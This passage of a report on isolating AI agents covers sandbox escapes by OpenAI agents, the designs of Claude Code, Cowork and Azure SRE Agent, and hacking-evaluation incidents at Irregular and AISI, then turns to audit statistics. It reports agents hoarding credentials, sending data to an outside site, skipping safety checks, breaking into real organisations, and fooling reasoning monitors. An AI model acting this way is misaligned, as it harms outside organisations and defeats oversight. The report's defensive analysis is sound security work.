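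OpenAI has reasons to prefer this account, since the incident is easier to excuse if the cause was a new kind of attacker rather than a badly placed server. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also uses the incident to argue for stricter standards across the industry. But Horatau's reading leaves some things unexplained. The agents also broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which had not designed OpenAI's network. The rebuilt package service lasted two days. OpenAI's models still found ways out after the company redesigned its environment with this attack in mind.

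The bad network layout seems to explain the July incident better than the agents' abilities do. If the package service had been unable to contact the internet, agents could not have escaped through it using the flaws in its software alone. The agents' abilities matter more for deciding what a fix has to withstand. A network designer could once treat an unknown flaw in an internal package server as a remote risk, because someone skilled would have to get inside and have a reason to look for it. At OpenAI, more than a thousand capable agents were already inside, and they had plenty of time and had tasks they could not finish.

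The designer should assume that an agent will take over any service it can contact, and then ask what that service can reach. OpenAI's original layout fails this check because the service could reach the internet and every other sandbox that used it. A reviewer could have seen this in April, before the first note appeared, without knowing of any flaw in the software.

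## Agents on laptops and other persistent machines

OpenAI's agents gained a great deal from one server that persisted after their sandboxes ended. Almost everything on a developer's laptop persists after a task ends, including years of files, logged-in accounts, running databases and notes from earlier sessions. People usually run an agent there to use these things, so replacing the laptop with an empty virtual machine would remove much of the agent's value along with the risk.

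Some of the work can't move into a sandbox or the cloud. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox that Prasakis built for Macs, runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test a native Mac application. Claude Cowork can now run in the cloud, but according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, it still needs a connection to the user's computer to open local files, use tools installed there, or control the user's browser or screen.

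Other work could move to ephemeral environments, but the agent would lose what it has learned at each reset unless its notes were saved elsewhere. Microsoft tells customers that Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud services, will know their systems' layout and common failures after a week and will suggest preventive measures after a month.

### Claude Code under operating-system rules

Claude Code normally runs on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. It includes a sandbox that uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap to restrict shell commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, this sandbox is off by default and doesn't work on native Windows. Without it, a command can access whatever the developer can.

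The sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. When it is on, a command can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. It can still read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the developer has to name each one.

The network rules are stricter. Commands have no direct network access, and the list of allowed sites starts empty. In the usual interactive mode, Claude Code asks the developer about each new site. A hidden instruction in the invoice project could therefore get a command to read the developer's cloud key, but the command could send the key only to a site that was already approved or that the developer carelessly approved when asked.

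Claude Code's own file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code starts automatically at set moments) run with the developer's full access. Docker and most database drivers don't work in the sandbox. Anthropic suggests exempting the commands that need them, which removes the sandbox's file and network limits from those commands. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code continues without it by default, but an administrator can change that.

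Almost everything in this arrangement persists after the task ends, including the project, Claude Code's settings and notes, and many of the developer's approvals. Other programs on the laptop use the same files and accounts.

### Claude Cowork and its attached folders

Many Cowork users are office workers who can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. In the desktop version, Claude's shell commands and code run in a Linux virtual machine with access to the folders the user has attached, a scratch area and some read-only reference material. The user's main credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the laptop's keychain (the operating system's password store).

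According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Claude's built-in file tools, web fetching and local tool servers run outside the virtual machine, directly on the laptop, where the application's permission checks limit them. Anthropic moved the tool servers out of the virtual machine partly because some have to work with programs on the laptop, such as databases. Claude has no sandbox when it operates the user's applications through the screen.

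A bad command in the virtual machine can therefore damage the attached folders, and a bad action through a connector (a link to an outside service such as email) can do damage beyond them. *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, notes that Cowork always asks before permanently deleting a file. But overwriting a contract with the wrong version can do as much harm as deleting it.

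Since July 2026, Cowork sessions have run in the cloud by default, and only existing desktop installations can still run them locally. Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. A proxy outside the sandbox controls its outbound network traffic, and the sandbox's tokens expire within hours.

The cloud session is ephemeral, but it can still open files in connected folders on the user's persistent machine through the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Cowork*, cloud sessions also start with what Claude remembers from the user's chats and add to that memory. One drawback is that files that local code could once have processed on the laptop now go to Anthropic's servers, although anything Claude itself read was already sent there.

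### Azure SRE Agent and production systems

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in a company's cloud systems and can repair them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) Microsoft says the agent can take any action that Azure's command-line tool offers. It can also connect to Amazon's and Google's clouds. A team may share one agent and its memory and connections.

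In Microsoft's account of the agent's first year in production, Mehta and Agarwal describe four failures, none of which involved an attacker. Two of them arose because the first design ran the harness, the credentials and the model's code on one machine:

- During a test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent got a researcher to complete a new login, then saved the resulting tokens to disk. The design assumed that only the harness could obtain credentials, but the agent could read the harness's source code.
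- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a screenshot from an alert to a free text-recognition site on the public internet. This was a test image, but a real one could have shown customer data.

Microsoft then kept the harness in a trusted system and moved the model's code and tools into a microVM that blocks outgoing traffic by default. Tools in the microVM request credentials as usual but receive a handle that works for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. A proxy outside the microVM exchanges the handle for a real, short-lived credential. The handle grants much narrower access than a token that lasts a whole session. However, each microVM belongs to an agent rather than to a single incident, and the agent's memory, connections and shared settings persist.

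The agent's authority is harder to confine than its code. Mehta and Agarwal say that the agent can read data unattended but needs a person's approval to make changes, and that the system blocks deletions. Microsoft's product documentation also describes an Autonomous mode for customers who have come to trust the agent with a particular kind of problem. Microsoft says that if the agent lacks permission for an action, an administrator can temporarily lend it their own permissions. One bad action could therefore affect any production system that the agent's or the administrator's identity can access.

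| | Claude Code, sandbox on | Claude Cowork, local version | Azure SRE Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What persists | The whole laptop, including settings, notes and saved approvals | Attached folders, settings and session history | Memory, connections and shared settings |
| What is shared | Files and accounts, with the developer's other programs | Attached folders, with the user's other programs | One agent, among a whole team |
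| Who holds the credentials | The developer's account; commands can read credential files unless the developer protects them | The laptop's keychain; the virtual machine gets a session token | A proxy outside the microVM |
| What one bad action could reach | For a shell command: the project, nearly every readable file, and approved sites | For code in the virtual machine: attached folders and approved sites; connectors reach further | Production systems, within the agent's permissions and approval rules |

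### Stored credentials

A credential on a persistent machine is worth stealing because it will probably still work tomorrow. Agents can also spread credentials even when there is no attacker. In the third failure that Microsoft describes, the agent found a secret left in a customer's code repository. It repeated the secret in its investigation report and also stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it. The secret was then in two more places that nobody would check when replacing leaked credentials.

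Short-lived credentials reduce what a thief gets, and placeholders like Microsoft's handles keep the real credential out of the sandbox. Claude Code has a similar option, but it needs careful configuration. A developer can hide a secret within a file by supplying a pattern that identifies it. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default.

Neither remedy covers a secret that arrives as ordinary data, in a log, a configuration file or the output of a legitimate command. Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, but the filter can remove only the secrets it recognises. A short-lived credential can also still be misused during the minutes when it is valid.

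### Files that run later

A harmful change to the invoice project's test script does damage when the developer later runs the script outside the sandbox, and settings files can cause the same problem. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that could let Claude Code run code from a newly downloaded project before asking the developer whether to trust it. Claude Code's designers had assumed that loading a project's settings was harmless. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer, and its sandbox stops commands from changing shell start-up files, hooks and most of Claude Code's own settings. Anthropic also offers a separate tool that runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox. On Linux, this tool builds its list of files to protect at startup, so it may not protect a repository that the agent creates later.

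Read-only mounts protect folders that the agent only needs to read. They can't protect the project itself, because the agent has to change it. The remaining safeguard is to review the agent's changes, and Anthropic advises users to check every writable folder after an unattended run. But a long run can change hundreds of files, and people tire of reviewing code much as they tire of permission prompts.

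### Contaminated memory

An agent can cause harm by acting on an accurate memory. In the fourth failure in Microsoft's account, the agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead with the shutdown. An attacker might have got the same result by planting a false memory of a safe shutdown.

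Cowork users can turn memory off for a single task, but only before they send the first message. A scheduled rebuild can also wipe an agent's notes, but this destroys the knowledge that made a long-running agent useful. If the rebuild restores the notes, it also restores any contamination in them. Anthropic expects automatic memory checks at the start of each session to become more common. Such a check would probably not have prevented the shutdown, because nothing in the memory looked hostile.

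Requiring fresh evidence before a risky action is a better remedy for this case. Microsoft is building a guard outside the agent that scores each proposed action on what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence is current. An action with missing evidence would go to a person. Mehta and Agarwal call this the least settled part of their design.

### Leaks between users and sessions

In April 2026, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Azure SRE Agent that exposed one customer's sessions to others. The service checked that a visitor's login token was valid but not that the visitor belonged to the right organisation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903* (2026), an entry in the security company's database, reports that outsiders could silently watch commands, conversations and credentials in real time. A second flaw, published in August, let someone with some access already gain more. INCIBE's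 *CVE-2026-62830* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.9 out of 10.

Leaks can also happen through tools that nobody thinks of as part of the agent. After the exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials, researchers at Anthropic posted the prompt that had worked in the company's chat system to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some internal agents read those messages, so the team added a distinctive marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

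Separate identities are the main remedy for a shared agent. A session should be able to take only actions that the person asking may take and that the environment also permits. If a trainee may only read logs, and the agent can read logs and restart servers, the trainee's session should only read logs. If the agent uses one powerful account for everybody, the trainee can restart servers too. Microsoft's design instead limits each session by choosing its tools, memory and credentials according to the caller's role.

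This remedy fails if the code that checks identities is wrong, as it was in April. It also does little on a laptop, where the agent usually acts as its user and has no identity of its own to restrict. Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have separate identities or inherit their users' permissions.

### Access that builds up

An agent can end up with too much access through a series of small changes. If a developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks about a new site, the site stays allowed in future sessions. A saved rule that approves a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox if it fails inside. The supplier of a remote tool can also change what the tool does after the user has approved it. Microsoft found that one type of tool server could do this without any warning in the protocol. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited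 to run* reports Microsoft's warning about the self-hosted agent, including that this kind of change may look like ordinary configuration drift.

Expiry dates on approvals greatly reduce the number of sites an agent can contact. If a developer permanently approves one new site a week, the agent can contact 52 more sites after a year. If each approval lapses after four weeks, the agent can contact only about four of them at any time. Claude Code's auto mode can restrict access further by allowing a site for a single command.

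Scheduled rebuilds remove whatever has accumulated on the machine. For organisations that insist on trying OpenClaw, Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends a dedicated virtual machine or separate computer, dedicated credentials with few privileges, non-sensitive data, continuous monitoring and a plan for rebuilding. But a rebuild does not revoke permissions held elsewhere, so someone has to list and revoke them separately. An email provider will still honour access that the user granted before the rebuild, and Cowork's scheduled tasks run in the cloud even when the laptop is shut.

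### Why sandboxes are awkward to use

Most of these remedies make the agent less convenient, and developers can usually decline them. Prasakis asked 33 current and former users of sandboxes for coding agents what had caused them trouble. Eight had needed to set everything up again, including their tools and logins, and eight had struggled with networking. Seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Fewer mentioned installation, managing several sandboxes, speed and crashes. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty, but six of the seven former users thought the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

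Among 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, 11 knew of no good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. The sample is small, came largely from Prasakis's own contacts, and leans towards security professionals. Still, the answers suggest that turning sandboxes on by default would add more users than making them easier to use.

Prasakis then turned the three most common complaints into 23 tests and applied them to five microVM products for Macs, including his own. A product passed a test if it had a documented feature for the task, however clumsy.

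| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Set-up (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

The products tied for first place differ in an important way. SideKernel won points for pasting images and copying text between the sandbox and the Mac. It lost a point because its users can't allowlist sites of their choice, which the other four products support, so it is arguably the weakest of the five at network separation. The totals are a poor guide to which product to choose, because every test counts equally and Prasakis, who ran the tests, also built SideKernel. He acknowledges both problems.

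Several of the features that count in SideKernel's favor also weaken its sandbox boundary. SideKernel mounts the current folder automatically, so the agent can destroy anything in it. It also makes the sandbox's network ports available on the Mac, which could expose a malicious service there. Prasakis lists both as accepted risks. A "save" command keeps installed packages for later sandboxes, which addresses the complaint about repeated setup but also keeps any malicious packages.

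*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes prototypes that address the same complaints differently. The agent stays on the Mac with its usual settings and login, and only its commands run in a Linux sandbox. The user chooses which folders the sandbox can read and whether it can change them. The sandbox has no network access unless the user allows specific sites, and a proxy keeps API keys out of it. The simplest version takes two commands to start, though the user must still decide which folders to make writable.

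A virtual machine also shuts out the security software that companies use to monitor employees' computers. Customers raised this with Anthropic while evaluating Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that must monitor its laptops live may have to choose between monitoring the agent and confining it properly.

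## Checking that an environment is really isolated

A company whose monitoring tools can't see into a virtual machine needs another way to check that the machine is isolated. A design document and a setting marked "network access: off" are both weak evidence. Someone who says an environment is isolated may mean that they intended it to be, that they configured controls to isolate it, or that they tested those controls while the agent was running.

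Each of these can be true without the next. For example, six *Sandman* sandboxes were labelled as blocked but could reach the internet. A test must also run under the network rules that apply while the agent works, since these can differ from the rules used during set-up.

### Exercises that everyone thought were sealed

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, out of 141,006 in which it could have obtained internet access. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

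The exercises came from Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. In each one, Claude had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but the machines were connected, so Claude didn't have to escape from anything. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the open connection.

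In the most serious incident, agents obtained an organisation's credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 outside systems ran malicious software that an agent had published. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its report.

In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident that its first review had missed, which brought the total to seven runs. That review had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident dated from January, so at least one exercise had internet access about six months before anybody noticed.

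Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the open internet access as a mistake, and concentrates on one exercise whose fictional target company turned out to share its name with a real website. In November, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls were not configured for the tests and that the company fixed the problem the same day. Anthropic had stated in its prompt that the environment was meant to be isolated, and Irregular ran the machines, but neither company checked the connection carefully enough to find that it was open.

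Other developers had also relied on Irregular. OpenAI says that Irregular told it on 29 July about a misconfiguration that had let OpenAI's models break into a real website, again after a prompt had told them they had no internet access. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) adds Meta to the list, and Willison quotes a news report that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during an Irregular test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, which seems right because even careful companies can share an untested assumption if they use the same supplier.

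The total number of incidents is still unclear. Irregular says that the public disclosures all stem from one underlying issue and a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also complains that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it doesn't give the number of simulations, so nobody else can work out how many incidents there were.

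### An opening that was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different problem in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

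AISI had given these agents internet access on purpose, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. In Prasakis's terms, the north boundary was open. The south boundary held, since the agents ran in virtual machines and none tried to break out of them or attack AISI's other systems. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts, so GitHub served as a shared store.

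An auditor should therefore record the two cases differently. AISI's environments were configured as intended but were never network-separated. The Irregular exercises were supposed to be network-separated but were misconfigured. If an auditor tested only whether the settings match the policy, AISI's environments would pass and Irregular's would fail, even though agents in both reached real systems.

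The two cases also differ in how long the activity lasted. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behavior began, and stopped every run within about an hour. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs. AISI was somewhat lucky, because its alert came from general security monitoring. The agents were allowed to use the internet, so a less noticeable transfer might have looked normal. Detection should be easier in an environment that is supposed to be sealed, because any outgoing connection to an unapproved destination is a fault, whatever data it carries.

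AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), it has since tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring of each evaluation, and reassessed how it designs the tests. It then resumed most of the paused tests. Internet access in its hacking exercises now needs a specific justification.

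### The agent's opinion is poor evidence

In the Irregular exercises, an internal Anthropic research model spent a significant amount of time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, a check that the two companies had missed. It wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica and carried on. Much later it realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack.

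Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that Claude had believed its prompt, but it now thinks this was too generous. In its September assessment, it says the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious software, that its environment was real, it still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

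Anthropic tested whether new monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. Monitors that examine a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behavior reliably. A record of network connections is also useful because an agent's reasoning doesn't change what was recorded.

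Falsely telling an agent in its prompt that it is isolated may also cause harm, because it gives the agent a reason to treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends giving an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of stating that there is no access, because the instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

### What Anthropic changed

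Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before restarting, it moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It also installed a classifier that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

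Anthropic also searched the transcripts of its recent internal tests. In runs that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had exploited various misconfigurations, though none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox. A simple check can catch many such misconfigurations.

Some of the wider changes came before the July incidents. Since April, Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and has retired some shared internal services. It says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies run.

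Every outside organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking must now commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic says it also follows itself:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection goes to the model's own API, and the keys for it stay outside the sandbox.
- The tester verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
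- Before the evaluation, the model under test looks for ways out, with people supervising closely.
- The tester confirms that the exercise has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets, actions and networks are in scope.
- A monitor watches the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of scope.

Live internet access is still possible as an exception, in which case Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. The tester should also check which accounts a sandbox can use on the permitted API, since a gap there led to the Cowork leak.

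Several of these practices would each have addressed the known failure. It is harder to judge whether testers will follow them. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and a manual check is easy to skip on that schedule. Anthropic has promised to work more rigorously with its suppliers to confirm their security. It has also given METR wide access for an initial eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, but that won't establish whether the environments in use now are isolated.

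### Trying the doors

The most direct check is to attempt forbidden connections from inside the environment before the agent starts. Suppose the sandbox for the invoice repair may contact only one internal package service. A script runs in the sandbox with the same account and settings as the agent's commands. It tries to reach an outside server by name and by IP address, then another sandbox, then the service that issues cloud credentials. It also tries to fetch something from outside through the package service.

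The operator should own the outside server so they can check its log for any request that arrived, even if the reply never got back to the sandbox. The script should also make one permitted connection. If that fails too, the test itself may be broken, and the refused connections wouldn't be evidence of isolation.

A similar script can check for leftover or shared state. It writes a random string everywhere the sandbox can write, including the package service. The operator then destroys the sandbox, starts a new one and searches for the string. If the string turns up, the place where it was found either survives the reset or is shared between sandboxes.

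A basic connection test would very probably have exposed the open network in the Irregular exercises within seconds. It is less likely to catch an escape route that runs through a series of software flaws, because it checks only the routes its writer thought of. It might well have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's rebuilt package service. Anthropic therefore wants the model itself to study the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The attempt is made without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, to limit the damage if the model gets out.

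### Reading the settings and the traffic

A connection test reveals little about why a connection failed. The outside server may have been down, or a temporary fault may have blocked a route that will later reopen. To fill this gap, the operator reads the environment's currently loaded firewall rules, network cards, routes, mounted folders and credentials, and a program lists every difference from the written policy.

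The settings must come from the running system, because a configuration file records only what somebody wanted. Checking that file against the policy just compares two statements of intent. In *Sandman*'s case, both would have listed the six sandboxes as blocked. Even a perfect match doesn't help if the policy is wrong, for example because whoever wrote it approved a package service without considering what that service can contact.

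Traffic logs cover the period after the first two checks, while the agent works. Like the other controls, logging should happen outside the sandbox, and all outbound traffic must pass through the logging point. Operators also need logs from the shared services. If the invoice agent gets the package service to contact a stranger's server, the sandbox's traffic log shows only an approved connection to the package service.

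Refused connections are also worth checking, because a burst of them suggests that an agent is looking for a way out or that its task needs something the sandbox lacks. Monitors can spot a connection from a sealed network to a public address without judging what the agent is doing inside the exercise. Irregular complains, with some justification, that monitoring hacking tests is difficult because nearly everything in the logs looks like an attack, but this mainly affects judgements about behaviour inside the exercise.

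### Proof from the processor

All of these checks assume that whoever reports the results is honest and competent. Hardware attestation can give a developer that hires an outside tester some evidence that doesn't depend on the tester's word. As a machine starts, trusted hardware or firmware computes a fingerprint of the software being loaded. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that the machine's operator can't extract, and the developer compares the signed fingerprint with that of the agreed software. Processors that support confidential virtual machines, which Airlock uses, generally offer attestation.

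The signature shows what software started and that it started on genuine hardware, but not that the software is free of flaws or that an agent hasn't taken control of it since. It also covers only what the processor measured. If the network rules are part of the measured software, a missing rule changes the fingerprint and the developer notices. But if a separate firewall elsewhere in the data centre enforces the rules, the fingerprint is the same whether the firewall is on or off, so an attested machine could have had the same open connection as in the Irregular exercises.

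### When a passed test expires

A test result applies only to the environment as it was when the test ran. A new image, an edited firewall rule, an updated package service or an extra tool can open a route out, so the tests should be rerun after any of these changes. They should also be rerun for a new model, even if nothing else has changed, because a stronger model may find a way out that an earlier one missed.

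Irregular points out that somebody can register a website under a fictional company's name after the test designers have checked that the name is free, and it plans to recheck its evaluations before each run. That is sensible, though Woodward notes in The Record that it helps only with names that became real later, and Irregular doesn't say whether this one did. Blocking the connection would have made the name harmless whether the site was registered before or after the check.

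Tests should cover the response to a failure. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance dated 12 November 2026 on the Australian government's cyber security site, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and to use credentials they can revoke quickly.

### How much a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor picks 200 environments at random from a large number, tests each one, and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of a clean audit is (1 − *p*)^200. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual upper bound:

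*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

If 1.5% of the environments were open, an audit of this size would miss all of them only one time in twenty. For an audit of *n* environments, the equivalent share is about 3/*n*.

| Environments audited, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of catching a 1-in-100 failure | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% | 0.6% |
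| 200 | 1.5% | 87% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

The failures that Anthropic first reported were rarer than any in the table, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. An auditor who read 200 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 0.85% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 55,000.

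But those six are only the runs in which an agent did harm, and open environments must have been more common. Irregular says that models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, including in the exercise whose network was open. If, for illustration, 1% of the 141,006 runs had an open connection, testing the connection in 200 random environments would have had an 87% chance of finding the fault. That is about a hundred times the chance of finding it by reading 200 transcripts for harm. An auditor should therefore test for open connections, since most agents that could have left the simulation stayed inside it.

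The 1.5% bound also assumes that the test never misses a failure. If the test catches only half of the open environments, the bound doubles to about 3%. Anthropic's searches show how hard it is to know this catch rate. After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This found all four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time.

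A third assumption is that the 200 environments are independent, which is rarely true. If they all come from five templates, and every copy of a template has the same settings, the auditor has examined only five distinct configurations. With five clean results, the upper bound on the share of faulty templates is about 45%. In the Irregular incidents, one supplier's mistake was repeated in the same way across many runs and several customers.

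Operators can avoid much of this arithmetic by running the automated connection test every time an environment starts. The test takes seconds and removes the sampling error, though it can still miss routes it doesn't try. Random audits then make sense for checks that take more work, such as supervised escape attempts, and should cover every template before repeating any. Anyone counting isolated agents should put environments that have passed no test in a separate "unverified" category.

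## How to define and calculate the share

Once an operator has sorted its agents' environments into isolated, not isolated and unverified, the hard part of calculating the isolated share is choosing the numerator and denominator. Depending on that choice, a company can truthfully report either 90% or 19% from the same day's records.

### The formula and a worked example

The operator keeps one record for each session, meaning one continuous run of one agent. For record *i*:

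- *a*ᵢ is the amount of activity, in whatever unit the operator has chosen;
- *e*ᵢ is 1 if the environment was ephemeral and 0 if it wasn't;
- *n*ᵢ is 1 if the environment was network-separated and 0 if it wasn't;
- *w*ᵢ is a weight, which is 1 unless the operator wants some activity to count for more.

The isolated share, with both sums taken over all records, is

Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ*e*ᵢ*n*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

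A record with a 0 for either condition counts toward the denominator but not the numerator. A record should get a 1 for a condition only if that condition held for the whole session. If an agent had open internet access for two minutes of a ten-minute session, it could have used those two minutes to send out data it collected during the other eight.

Suppose in one day a company runs 9,000 ten-minute sessions in isolated sandboxes, 800 two-hour sessions on laptops, and 200 agents on persistent servers for all 24 hours. Every weight is 1. An agent-hour is one agent running for one hour.

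| Where the agents run | Sessions | Agent-hours | Average number running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated sandboxes | 9,000 | 1,500 | 62.5 |
| Laptops | 800 | 1,600 | 66.7 |
| Persistent servers | 200 | 4,800 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 7,900 | 329.2 |
| Isolated share | 90% | 19% | 19% |

The first two shares differ so much because sessions outside the sandboxes last 6.4 hours on average, about 38 times as long as those inside.

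The average number of agents running at once is the rate at which sessions start multiplied by how long they last. Sandbox sessions start at a rate of 375 an hour and last a sixth of an hour, so the average is 62.5. Dividing a group's agent-hours for the day by 24 gives the same number. Because the divisor is the same for every group, each group's share of the agents running at once equals its share of agent-hours.

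A count at a single moment can still be far off. If all the sandbox and laptop sessions fall within ten working hours, 150 sandboxed agents run alongside 160 on laptops and 200 on servers during those hours, so the share is 29%, while at three in the morning it is zero. A company that reports how many agents run "at once" should therefore average over a stated period.

The 90% is the chance that a randomly picked session was isolated, and the 19% is the chance that a randomly picked hour of agent activity was. The 19% is usually more useful for security, because an agent that runs all day has more time to make a mistake or open a malicious file. However, an agent-hour counts the same whether the agent is busy or slow. Counting tool calls would correct for that, but most tool calls are harmless, such as listing a folder.

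### What counts as one agent

The word "agent" can mean a stored configuration or a running program. According to Pluto Security's *inside claude managed agents*, an agent in Anthropic's hosted service is a configuration consisting of a model, its instructions and its tools. An environment is a container template, and a session is one running instance of an agent in an environment. A company with three agents in this sense might run 10,000 sessions a day. If two of those agents specify a sealed sandbox, "67% of our agents are isolated" would be true but nearly meaningless, so the isolated share has to be calculated from running instances.

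Sub-agents, which are agents that do part of another agent's task, are harder to count. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents delegating dozens of tasks in this way. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 sub-agents defined in 131 code repositories. The median repository defined two and the maximum was 17, but each definition can run many times.

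Counting each sub-agent separately could raise the isolated share substantially. Suppose every sandbox session in the example starts four sub-agents that run for the full ten minutes, while the other sessions start none. The isolated share rises from 90% to 98% by count and from 19% to 54% by agent-hours, although the company has moved no additional work into sandboxes.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a paper about how populations of agents grow, offers a better rule. It counts active systems, not machines, processes or model calls, and treats a controller and its sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system. For the isolated share, the rule should also require that every environment a system uses qualifies as isolated. Otherwise an agent running on a laptop could be counted as isolated because it sends small jobs to a sandbox and reads back the results. This requirement would also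 exclude a sandboxed agent with a calendar or database tool running elsewhere, and a system whose sub-agent keeps its own notes between sessions, which Claude Code allows.

Some agents run no commands and act only through fixed tools, such as one that looks up orders for a customer-service team. They have no execution environment to isolate, so they belong in a separate category. Counting them as isolated would inflate the share for a company with many simple chatbots.

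The operator also has to decide whether an agent counts while it waits. If the 200 server agents each work two hours a day and spend the rest waiting for an alert, counting only working time cuts their total from 4,800 agent-hours to 400 and raises the isolated share to 43%. Waiting time on a persistent machine arguably should count, since an attacker can still use the machine's credentials and background processes. However, a machine in one of the warm pools that Kubernetes describes has no agent to count until its session arrives.

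### Which agents, and when

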